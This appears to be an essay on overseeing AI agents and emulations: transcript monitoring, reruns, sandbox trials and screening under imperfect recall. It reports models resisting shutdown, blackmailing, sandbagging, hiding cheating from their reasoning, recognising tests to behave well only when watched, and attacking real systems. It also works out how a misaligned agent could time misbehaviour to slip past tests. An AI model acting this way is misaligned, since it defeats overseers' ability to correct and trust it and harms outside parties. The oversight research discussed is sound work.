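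The decline may continue. Astra uses a looped design, which lets a model do more of its processing without writing it out. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until humans could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

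*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that developers can train models to be easier to monitor. The training would need care, because if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. OpenAI is also investigating ways to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

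OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. Reading a language model's activations would be the closest equivalent to reading an emulation's neural states. In both cases, it is uncertain whether a method that works in tests would detect spontaneous deception.

All of this evidence concerns language models whose habits of reasoning come largely from reinforcement learning. A learned imitation built on such a model could well have the same weaknesses. We can learn little from these findings about an emulation, which would reason silently unless its owner asked it not to.

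### What limits the reviewer

An owner who runs the agent can read the transcript without anyone's consent, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Outsiders have less access. The investigators at OpenAI worked from whatever the company gave them, which for their first two visits covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

Corporate monitors and people overseeing imitated human agents both have limited attention, so a reviewer should start with the most consequential decisions rather than page one of the transcript. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 decisions a month and 12 of them account for most of the money it commits. If tracing one decision back through the transcript takes five hours, the reviewer can cover all 12 in 60 hours and spend the remaining time on a random sample of the others.

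Interpreting a transcript takes knowledge that a reviewer builds up slowly, such as what an agent's abbreviations mean and which of its colleagues can approve a purchase. A company that hires a new reviewer every quarter will keep repeating the PHASEONE mistake. But a reviewer who stays for years may come to see everything from the agent's side, as the AI reviewers did within a single transcript. The company could keep one experienced reviewer and periodically have a newcomer examine the same decisions independently.

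Reviewers also need outside evidence to check the integrity of the record, and this is easier to get for some kinds of empire-building than for others. The access system can report how many databases an agent can open, how much processor time it uses and how many copies it has started. A steady rise in those numbers is a warning, even if every request sounded reasonable. Influence over colleagues can't be counted this way, so reviewers have to look for it in the transcript and then ask the colleagues about it.

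## Rerunning the same agent under changed conditions

A transcript covers only what happened. If a division head signs a bad contract the week before her bonus is due, no record will show whether she would have signed it a month later. She lives through that week only once, so the board can't observe the effects of luck, skill and intent separately. A loss might come from a fall in the oil price, poor judgement or a private arrangement with the supplier.

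Companies partly get round this by looking for other evidence of what a manager did. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out when such evidence is worth using to set her pay. Let x be the profit, y another signal, and a the manager's action, which the owner can't see. The signal adds nothing if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

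The action appears only in the factor h, which doesn't contain the signal y, so anyone who knows the profit learns nothing more about the action from the signal. If the probability can't be factored this way, a contract that bases pay on both profit and the signal can leave the owner and the manager better off, even if the signal is noisy. The gain arises because the manager dislikes risk and the better contract makes her pay depend less on luck.

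Rivals' profits are often a useful signal, because the oil price affects them too. Suppose oil prices make every firm's yearly profit vary with a standard deviation of $30 million, and each firm's own luck adds independent variation of $10 million. If a board judges the manager only by its own firm's profit, the noise in that measure is about $32 million. If it subtracts the average profit of many rivals, the noise falls to about $10 million. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. It can't remove the firm's own luck, and it gives no evidence of what the manager intended.

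### Three kinds of rerun

The owner of an imitated agent can restore its saved state and put it through the same week again. Language models generate each word by a weighted random draw, and an emulation would probably need simulated randomness too, since real neurons are noisy. The owner can rerun the week with the same random draws, with different ones, or with some other condition changed.

| Rerun | What changes | What the owner must have stored | Question it answers |
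|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Nothing | The saved state, every input in order, the random numbers, and the software and hardware | Did this agent really produce this action from these inputs? |
| Resampling | The random numbers | The saved state, the inputs up to the decision, and some way of responding to whatever the agent does next | How often does the agent act this way in this situation? |
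| Counterfactual run | One chosen condition, usually with new random numbers | The same as for resampling, plus an altered condition that fits the rest of the history | What did the action depend on? |

An exact replay produces the same result every time, so repeating it adds no information. It can reveal that someone altered the agent's words in the log. But the replay takes its inputs from the log, so if a logged tool result is false, the agent will respond to the false result again.

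A counterfactual run should be compared with resampled runs under the original conditions. Suppose an agent pays a friendly supplier early, and the owner reruns the decision once without the bonus that depended on it and finds that the agent pays on the due date. If resampling shows that the agent pays on the due date 40 per cent of the time even with the bonus, that single run is weak evidence that the bonus mattered. With 100 runs of each version, a fall in early payments from 60 per cent to 30 per cent would be more than four times its standard error.

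The conditions an owner can change depend on the kind of agent. A language model's memory of a task is mostly its transcript so far, so an investigator can rewrite one line and start the model again. An emulation's memory of a meeting would be spread across its neurons, and nobody knows how to edit such a memory. Its owner could change what happens to the emulation after it was saved, but not what it remembers from before.

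### What 300 clean reruns show

Suppose an owner resamples an agent 300 times from the moment before a payment, and it never diverts the money. The true rate of diversion, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, we look for the value of p at which 300 clean runs would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If an agent diverts no payments in 300 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its diversion rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A rate of 1 per cent could still be very costly, since 400 copies each making 100 such payments a month would produce 400 diversions a month.

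The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. If the owner reruns the agent ten times from each of 30 moments, and the ten runs from any one moment always agree, the 300 runs amount to 30 tests and the upper bound is about 10 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the reruns. Suppose the agent steals only when the colleague who checks its payments is on leave. If she was at work at the saved moment, she is at work in every rerun, and the owner would learn no more about how the agent behaves in her absence from 300,000 clean runs than from 300. The owner could vary the conditions at random, but if her absence comes up in one run in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 runs will never include it. The owner has to think of the trigger and include it deliberately. The transcript may help. If it shows the agent repeatedly looking up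 the colleague's holiday dates, the owner can try rerunning the agent with her on leave.

### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

The best-known reruns of language models are Palisade Research's 2025 shutdown tests. Models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. One model, o3, often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Palisade then tried firmer instructions, the firmest of which said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", according to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. With firmer instructions, OpenAI's reasoning models resisted less, but still often. Grok 4, an xAI model, resisted slightly more, going from 93 to 97 per cent of runs, as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports.

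*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so trying to save its answers first counted as a failure. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

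| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The model learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown | 7 per cent |
| The researchers also tell it in advance that it must comply | 84 per cent |
| They add that complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100 per cent |
| They also warn that they will wipe the model and replace it | 100 per cent |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100 per cent |

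When the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers concluded that it was trying to reconcile two conflicting orders, and that the test was weak evidence of a drive to survive. With the clarified instructions, they also found no resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. By the calculation above, the upper bounds on the resistance rate are about 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 0.6 per cent for the OpenAI models. The researchers expect that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

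The researchers made two changes between the 84 per cent and 100 per cent results. One was to tell Gemini to keep asking for problems, because they had noticed that it sometimes stopped acting altogether and treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions on how to accept a shutdown rather than a greater tendency to accept one.

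One commenter argued that, despite the result, a model may still work out that being shut down would obstruct its task, and comply only because it gives an explicit order more weight. That would be worrying because nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. A respondent distinguished protecting one particular task from seeking to survive in general, and held that the experiment gives no additional evidence of the latter. Both positions fit the data, and whichever is right, an owner would still have reason to worry about situations that the orders don't cover.

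Suppose a board tells an imitated division head to close a sale and to hand over to her successor on Friday, and she delays the handover to finish the sale, which looks like entrenchment. The board then reruns her with the added instruction that the handover comes first. If she hands over on time in every rerun, the board has learned that its original orders were unclear and that clearer ones work, but not whether she minds losing the job.

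Anthropic's agentic-misalignment experiments, also from 2025, were less reassuring. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that models facing shutdown or replacement reasoned their way into blackmail or letting someone die. Some blackmailed when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, which suggested self-preservation. Explicit safety warnings against causing harm did not reliably stop the models, but Google DeepMind had tested a different change, a rule about which of two goals should give way.

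Later evidence is also divided. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fall to almost nothing when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The team added that businesses almost never write prompts with that emphasis. However, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models sabotaged the shutdown of other models even without it.

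### Whether a changed condition clears the agent

A condition may not explain misconduct even if the misconduct disappears when the owner changes it. *Why did my model do that?* led to a useful dispute about this. It examined sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by two models, o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The models took an arithmetic test after reading a document which said that the developers would remove a model's knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 50 per cent. In one variation, the study added an entry to the document's change log implying that the developers had never meant the models to see this rule. Sandbagging stopped, apparently because the models no longer took the rule as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

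A researcher from an earlier study of the same behaviour, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected that some combination of changes can almost always make misconduct disappear. He expected this to work even on a model built to sandbag. He also ran comparisons with 200 runs each. When a high score had unrelated consequences, o3 did not underperform significantly. When a high score meant losing knowledge or not being released, o3 underperformed under many wordings, including some without the sentence that the later study's researchers thought had confused it. They accepted that these results answered one of their objections, and had already conceded that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. But they still defended their own changes, which targeted only confusion and never told the models not to sandbag. They had also developed those changes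 on R1 before trying them on o3.

The critic seems right that an agent isn't cleared just because its misconduct disappears when conditions change. An owner should choose the changes before seeing results and should test the suspected motive as well as the excuse. If a manager signed a contract because she misread the approval rules, clearer rules should change her decision and a smaller bonus shouldn't. If she signed it for the bonus, we expect the reverse. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that a badly designed test can keep an investigator busy explaining the test's flaws.

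Changing one condition at a time can also miss a motive whose effect appears only when other motives are removed. In another experiment from *Why did my model do that?*, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor and target a population in Myanmar. The model added a warning for the investors in 65 per cent of runs. When the client monitored vehicles instead of people, this fell to 35 per cent. Moving the story to Sweden made almost no difference by itself, with warnings in 59 per cent of runs. But after the researchers had removed the model's other reasons for speaking up, the move to Sweden cut warnings from 19 to 3 per cent.

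The model's explanations did not match the results of the reruns. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors every time and ethical concerns in 84 per cent of cases, but removing the ethical problem had the largest effect of any single change. Executives also give respectable reasons for what they do, and boards cannot check those reasons by rerunning the decision.

### Reruns of real incidents

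The strongest evidence so far comes from misconduct outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. It said at the time that the models appeared to have believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, withdraws that explanation, partly because of reruns.

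Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its exercise trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Investigators reran it from just before it committed to this plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which it said the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned the original route completely only when the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

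Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In unmodified reruns, it acted against the company 69 per cent of the time, and adding a business record showing that the company was real made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, with nearly all of the remaining activity limited to reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator stopped it. Opus 4.7 had recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but apparently assumed it had permission. Both models attacked real systems, so their actions alone wouldn't show that they needed different safeguards. The reruns suggest that clear limits on access would have restrained Opus 4.7, but that strong hints would not have been enough to restrain Mythos 5.

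The timing of the reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. If an imitated manager shared this weakness, the owner would do better to repeat a limit at the moment of decision than to state it once at the start.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, had broken into several outside systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When investigators reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Anyone who had seen only the original run would have credited the model with a conscience, or at least a working safeguard.

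How reassuring the 5.5 per cent figure is depends on whether the model's successive chances to stop are independent. If they are, the model has about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within the next 200 actions. If it continues each time for the same reason, it may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The investigators also tested how much their own interference mattered. When they inserted a statement that the company was real into the model's reasoning, the model stopped every time. A neutral insertion raised the rate of stopping from 5.5 to 14 per cent, so inserting any text may have had some effect. Counterfactual runs need this kind of placebo because otherwise an owner may credit a particular change with an effect that any interruption would have had.

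The same model's target had gone offline before the model attacked anyone else. When the investigators changed its instructions to let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every rerun within four turns of discovering the problem. This supports giving managers an acceptable way to report that they can't meet a goal.

An owner can also keep the situation fixed and change the agent, which is relative performance evaluation without differences in the market. Anthropic put newer models into the same transcripts just before the harmful decisions. In Mythos 5's position, Claude Opus 5 never took the harmful step, while Mythos 5 itself held back only about 23 per cent of the time. In the internal model's position, Opus 5 almost always took it. But each newer model was continuing from another model's actions, and Anthropic doesn't regard the results as a reliable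 guide to how the newer models would behave from the start.

These reruns have other weaknesses. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although METR has an agreement to examine the incidents independently. And the momentum that carried Mythos 5 past a warning may be specific to language models, so we don't know whether an emulation would show it.

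### What prevents a true rerun

Exact replay can fail even when nothing appears to have changed. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. A machine that keeps three significant figures would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Large AI systems split each calculation between many processors, and the order of addition can depend on what else the machines are doing. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which word a model chooses, and everything after that word may differ. If each word had a one in 10,000 chance of changing this way, a replay of 10,000 words would have a 63 per cent chance of departing from the original.

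Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, though this usually slows the agent. The owner can instead give the saved agent the recorded history up to each word and check whether the recorded next word was a likely choice. This would expose most invented passages without a perfect replay.

The outside world is harder to restore. The owner can't make a supplier forget an email or bring back last June's oil price for another negotiation. Once the agent does something new, the owner has to invent the response. In Anthropic's longer reruns, a Claude model wrote the replies in place of the real systems. Rerunning a single decision needs no invented replies, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have carried out its plan. Each further step depends more on the simulation, and the agent may notice. The owner is then testing how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

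Faults in the agent's tools can also disappear in a rerun. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that normally looks up a buyer's orders but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the search. If an investigator reran the agent when there were few requests, the search would work and the agent would appear to have no problem.

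A restored agent also lacks whatever it learned after its last save. If an agent approved a suspicious payment in October, a refusal by a copy saved in March would prove little. The owner could save the agent's state before every large decision, or feed the March copy everything the agent received between March and October. The second method needs far less storage, but it works only if the replay is exact. Otherwise the copy may end up with different plans from the original's.

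Language-model agents on long tasks are harder to rerun accurately because their software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5 at different points and asked whether its actions could affect real systems, the share of yes answers rose from near zero to about 40 per cent after one such summary. An owner who restored the full transcript instead of the summary would be questioning a different agent from the one that acted.

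Finally, the agent may no longer be available. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on one internal OpenAI model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research, so Wijk and colleagues could read what those agents had written but couldn't rerun them. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This precaution is understandable, but it rules out the experiments that could best explain why the model helped to attack another company.

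Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the companies that use their agents, keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools for investigators. They also want investigators to have access to the system itself. For an imitated agent, this should include the saved state from before the incident and the exact software that ran it. An independent custodian could hold both in encrypted form and release them only for supervised reruns, so that a company could take a dangerous agent out of service without destroying the evidence.

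## Trials in a sandbox

A rerun helps explain a decision an agent has already made, but an owner would rather find out that an agent is dishonest before giving it any authority. Employers put new staff on probation for the same reason, and some also stage tests of honesty.

### Probation and staged tests of employees

An employee on probation does the real job for a few months while the employer can still dismiss her easily. This works well for finding people who can't do the work, because competence is hard to fake for that long, but poorly for finding dishonest people who are patient. Suppose a purchasing manager could take $5,000 a month in kickbacks and expects to stay for five years. If she waits out a six-month probation, she gives up $30,000 and can still take $270,000 over the remaining 54 months.

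An employee can't wait out a staged test, because she doesn't know when it will end. A police force might have someone hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether all of it reaches the property office, and a company might send its own staff fake emails asking for passwords. But employees can often recognise these tests. A stranger who offers a bribe in a new manager's first week looks suspicious, and colleagues warn each other about last month's fake email. The employer can also afford to stage only small temptations, so it won't test a purchasing manager by leaving her alone with $10 million.

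### Testing copies of one saved state

Copying removes some of these limits. Shulman proposed that an owner save an emulation, start copies of it, and subject them to exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. If the results show the copies are loyal, the owner would start more copies from the same saved state and give them the real work.

The working copies would have the same initial motives as the tested ones but no memory of the tests, so they couldn't warn each other or learn from experience what a test looks like. The owner could repeat a test thousands of times with small variations, and could leave a copy in sole charge of a simulated $10 million.

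To keep working copies from drifting from the state the owner tested, Shulman would run each one for a limited time and then replace it with a fresh copy. This requires emulations that consent to deletion, and he expects competition to favour groups of copies that accept it.

Early emulations may need more testing than later ones. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that the first productive emulations might be more like brain-damaged amnesiacs, gradually altered to work better, than like faithful copies of people chosen for their stability. The original person's references would be of little use in judging such an agent. But a business that waited for a more trustworthy emulation could lose an enormous competitive advantage, so it would be tempted to cut the trials short.

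Trials could be even more useful for a learned imitation, because they can show what the model does in situations that the manager's emails don't cover, such as having access to a bank account that nobody checks. The owner would learn about the model rather than the manager, but it is the model that will have access to the account.

An emulation of an experienced manager would know that companies test their agents. If it wants its fellow copies to get the job, it has a strong reason to behave well whenever it suspects a trial.

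### Tests the agent cannot tell from real work

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what an owner can do about an agent that behaves strategically in this way. In the paper's model, the agent is either aligned, meaning it wants what the owner wants, or misaligned. The task is a single choice between a good action and a bad one. The owner can't punish the agent or restrict its options, but can test it before deciding whether to deploy it on the real task.

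If a misaligned agent can recognise a test, it behaves well until the owner deploys it and then misbehaves, so the tests do not reveal the misalignment. Chen and colleagues therefore have the owner make every test look like the real task and erase the agent's memory after each one, which gives the agent what economists call imperfect recall. The agent knows how the scheme works but not whether it is facing a test, so it must misbehave with the same probability in tests and in the real task.

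Take a simple case in which the agent has to pass n tests before one real task, and the owner rejects it after a single failure. The agent wants only to misbehave in the real task. If it misbehaves with probability q on each occasion, its chance of reaching the real task and misbehaving there is

q × (1 − q)ⁿ

The agent fails the first test if it always misbehaves and misses its opportunity if it never does. Its best value of q is 1/(n + 1). At that value, an agent facing one test misbehaves half the time and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With nine tests, it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time. With 99 tests, those figures fall to 1 per cent and 0.37 per cent.

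Most of this protection comes from the agent's restraint. To pass all 99 tests about 37 per cent of the time, the agent has to behave well on 99 per cent of occasions, so it will probably behave well on the real task too. That may not be enough for an owner who deploys many copies. If a saved state passes the tests and the owner then starts 400 copies from it, each with one real task, about four of them will misbehave.

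In the full model, a misaligned agent also loses something when it has to do the real task honestly. Let that loss be 1 and let its gain from misbehaving be R. Its best chance of behaving well on each occasion is then

n/(n + 1) × R/(R + 1)

This formula approaches the simple case as R becomes very large. If R is 1, an agent facing nine tests behaves well 45 per cent of the time and passes all nine less than once in a thousand attempts.

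An ambitious manager probably isn't like this, since she would enjoy running a division even if she had to do it honestly. Chen and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. If honest work in the post is worth 1 to the agent and misbehaving there is worth 10, nine tests are enough to make it behave well every time. The agent would gain an extra 9 by cheating if the task were real, but it would lose a post worth 1 by cheating in any of the nine tests. This is the deterrence condition again, with loss of the post as the sanction.

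### Whether the owner can keep a promise

Chen and colleagues distinguish screening, which catches a misaligned agent before deployment, from discipline, which makes it behave better once deployed. The earlier example of an agent that dislikes honest work shows how the two compare. If the owner gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, the owner breaks even on an agent that behaves well with probability 1/(G + 1). The agent gains from deployment only if it behaves well with a probability below R/(R + 1).

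If G is 2 and R is 3, these figures are 33 and 75 per cent, and both sides gain from deployment within that range. If R is no more than 1/G, no such range exists, and the owner can do no better than to screen out every misaligned agent. The table shows the owner's average payoff when G is 2, R is 3 and half of all agents are misaligned.

| Outcome | Owner's average payoff |
|---|---|
| The owner deploys every agent, and misaligned ones always misbehave | 0.5 |
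| The owner deploys only aligned agents | 1.0 |
| The owner deploys every agent, and misaligned ones behave well 75 per cent of the time | About 1.6 |

To approach the highest payoff, the owner runs a very large number of tests and promises to deploy any agent that behaves well in slightly less than 75 per cent of them. A misaligned agent then behaves just well enough to qualify. This works only if the owner keeps the promise. An agent that behaves well 60 per cent of the time has failed but is still worth deploying, and an agent that expects the owner to relent will behave worse. Without a binding commitment, imperfect recall still lets the owner reach 1.0 in this example, but no more, which is twice what it would get without useful tests.

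An owner can also keep an agent uncertain without erasing its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random. Human employers have to use this version, because they can't erase their employees' memories. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A misaligned agent does best to misbehave on the first task, which has only a one in 100 chance of being real. But if the owner draws zero, it has to give the real task to an agent it has never tested. Chen and colleagues show that if the owner can't commit to doing this, the tests are useless, and the owner might as well decide based on its initial opinion of the agent.

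The scheme works better for some kinds of misconduct than others. Chen and colleagues point out that the owner has to be able to simulate the task and judge whether the agent did it well. A false invoice meets both conditions, but empire-building may not. It can take a manager two years to make herself indispensable, and each step may look reasonable. An owner could simulate two years of business, but it would have to simulate the suppliers, colleagues and rivals convincingly enough to fool someone who had worked with the real ones.

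The agent must also lose something if it fails. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it expects the owner to replace it with another with similar preferences. An owner who rejects a manager's June save and then tries her May save gives the June copies little reason to behave.

### When the agent can partly tell

Tests will rarely imitate real work perfectly. Suppose the agent gets a hint about whether each task is real, and the hint is equally reliable for tests and real work. In the simple case, its best strategy is to consider misbehaving only when the task looks real. The table shows its chance of reaching the real task and misbehaving there.

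| Tests before the real task | No useful hint | Hint right 90 per cent of the time | Hint right 99 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 per cent | 81 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 9 | 3.9 per cent | 35 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 99 | 0.37 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 37 per cent |

More tests can still make up for a good hint. Chen and colleagues prove that the owner can screen almost perfectly with enough tests, provided that every hint the agent might receive in the real task also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. But if a hint is right 99 per cent of the time, the owner would need nearly 10,000 tests to bring the agent's chance down to 0.37 per cent.

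This guarantee no longer holds if some hints appear only in the real task. Suppose an agent that dislikes honest work sometimes receives proof that it is in the real task, and otherwise cannot tell the real task from a test. If R is 3 and the proof arrives more than a quarter of the time, the agent can gain by misbehaving only when it has proof, and it will then pass any number of tests.

An owner can respond by making the tests look more like real work or by making real work look more like a test. For example, the owner could hold every payment for a day, so that the agent never gets immediate confirmation that money has moved. This slows the business down, and an agent that stays in the job will eventually see whether the goods arrive.

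### How well language models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well twelve language models can tell that someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. The researchers gave the models transcripts from a collection of 746 (413 from tests and 333 from real use) and asked them to tell the two kinds apart. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

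The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87. If a model gave a yes-or-no judgement that was equally reliable for tests and real work, a score of 0.89 would mean it was right 89 per cent of the time. That is close to the middle column of hints in the table above, where an agent that has to pass nine tests gets away with misconduct about a third of the time.

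Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on what models would notice without prompting, assuming that the models answer honestly. A model that hid its awareness would score too low. The wording of the question also affects the scores. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was practical when asked about motive, but usually identified the same transcripts as tests when asked about their origin. Every model tended to find conversations written by Claude models more realistic than those written by others, so the scores partly depend on which conversations the study included.

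Models also mention tests without being prompted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on giving outside evaluators access to AI companies, cites a rise in such remarks from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent while OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its technical report on the model, that the model's written awareness of tests is significantly higher than that of earlier models.

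A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing so. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words, and Anthropic found the same in Claude Opus 4.8. An owner who searched the transcript for the word "test" would therefore miss some instances.

There is evidence that agents can behave well in a test partly because they recognise it as one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. Anthropic had a similar result when it suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness in one of its models.

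Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions have no consequences. A copied manager might accept an obviously staged bribe out of curiosity, or because she thought the examiners wanted to see what came next. The owner might then reject an honest agent.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rated transcripts from an automated auditing tool as less realistic than matching real ones 95 per cent of the time. The 2026 study tested models inside the same kind of software that surrounds them in real use, with the same standing instructions and tool descriptions, and used extra computation to criticise and refine the audits. These methods substantially narrowed the gap in realism but did not close it.

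Part of the gap may be impossible to close. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks, which companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that understands its situation could reasonably suspect a test because of the task itself. A copied division head who suddenly gets unchecked control of the whole company's cash has good reason to be suspicious, however realistic the bank statements are. The owner could reduce this suspicion by increasing the agent's real authority in small steps and testing it only slightly beyond the authority it already has.

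We don't know how well an emulation would recognise tests. Language models learn from text that discusses AI tests, and much of their training consists of scored tasks. A manager has had neither experience, so her emulation should be less practised at spotting an artificial task. But the emulation would know her real job in detail, and might notice that a supplier she has dealt with for ten years no longer makes the same jokes.

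### When a trial reaches the outside world

A sandbox is also supposed to protect people outside it. That protection failed in the Anthropic exercises that reached real companies and in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

These incidents show a problem with keeping agents unsure about what is real. In the model by Chen and colleagues, uncertainty restrains a misaligned agent because it doesn't want to waste its one real opportunity on a test. But uncertainty may weaken the restraint of an agent that holds back mainly to avoid hurting people, since it has less reason to hold back the more it believes the people are simulated. Claude Mythos 5's apparent belief that its targets were simulated doesn't seem to explain its attacks, but such a belief might have more influence on a copied manager with an ordinary conscience.

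Running more tests also creates more opportunities for a leak. If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of affecting the outside world, and the tests are independent, 10,000 tests have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. In practice the tests probably aren't independent, because one wrong setting can connect every copy to the outside world at once. An owner should therefore check the isolation from outside before each batch, and stop every copy as soon as one makes contact with a real system.

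Some trials need a live internet connection, since an agent that can't reach its usual websites will notice. Harm caused in such a trial shows that the agent ignored its limits, but not that it could break out of a sealed environment. The owner can still make the agent's mistakes less damaging. It can give the agent account numbers that no bank will accept, so that a payment order fails if it reaches a real bank. It can also check that its fictional companies don't resemble real ones. The target in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise did resemble a real company.

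### Deceiving and deleting copies

If emulations have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, testing them may seriously wrong them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma. Her developer repeatedly makes her believe that she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the developer erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also deletes many copies of her in the process.

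Bradley and Saad argue that it is wrong to deceive someone on this scale when the deception isn't mainly for her benefit. They also argue that deleting a copy destroys a person. The developer can't easily claim self-defence, because a copy in a secure laboratory poses no immediate threat, and the developer created whatever danger there is. They compare the deletions to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might one day misuse their abilities. They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until these problems are resolved.

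A developer might reply that it gives its copies pleasant lives they would not otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad doubt that developers would pay for this, since most people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. A good life for one copy also doesn't compensate another that suffered.

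Consent is a better reply. Shulman observes that on some views of identity, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Someone who held that view could agree, before having her brain scanned, to unannounced tests and the deletion of short-lived copies. Every copy would remember agreeing. Bradley and Saad object to consent that a developer has produced by deception or brainwashing, but she would give this consent before the developer had any control over her mind.

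Imperfect recall also requires less deception than Emma's developer used. The owner can truthfully tell the agent that most of its tasks will be tests, as long as the agent can't identify which ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated simulation with altered memories may be unethical, and leave the question to later work.

Advance consent favours people who don't mind deletion, and their copies would be harder to deter at work. A copy may also change its mind halfway through a test, when nobody outside the sandbox has to listen. The owner could keep tests short, avoid staging bereavements or other severe distress, and store the tested copies instead of deleting them, but the copy depends on the owner to do any of this.

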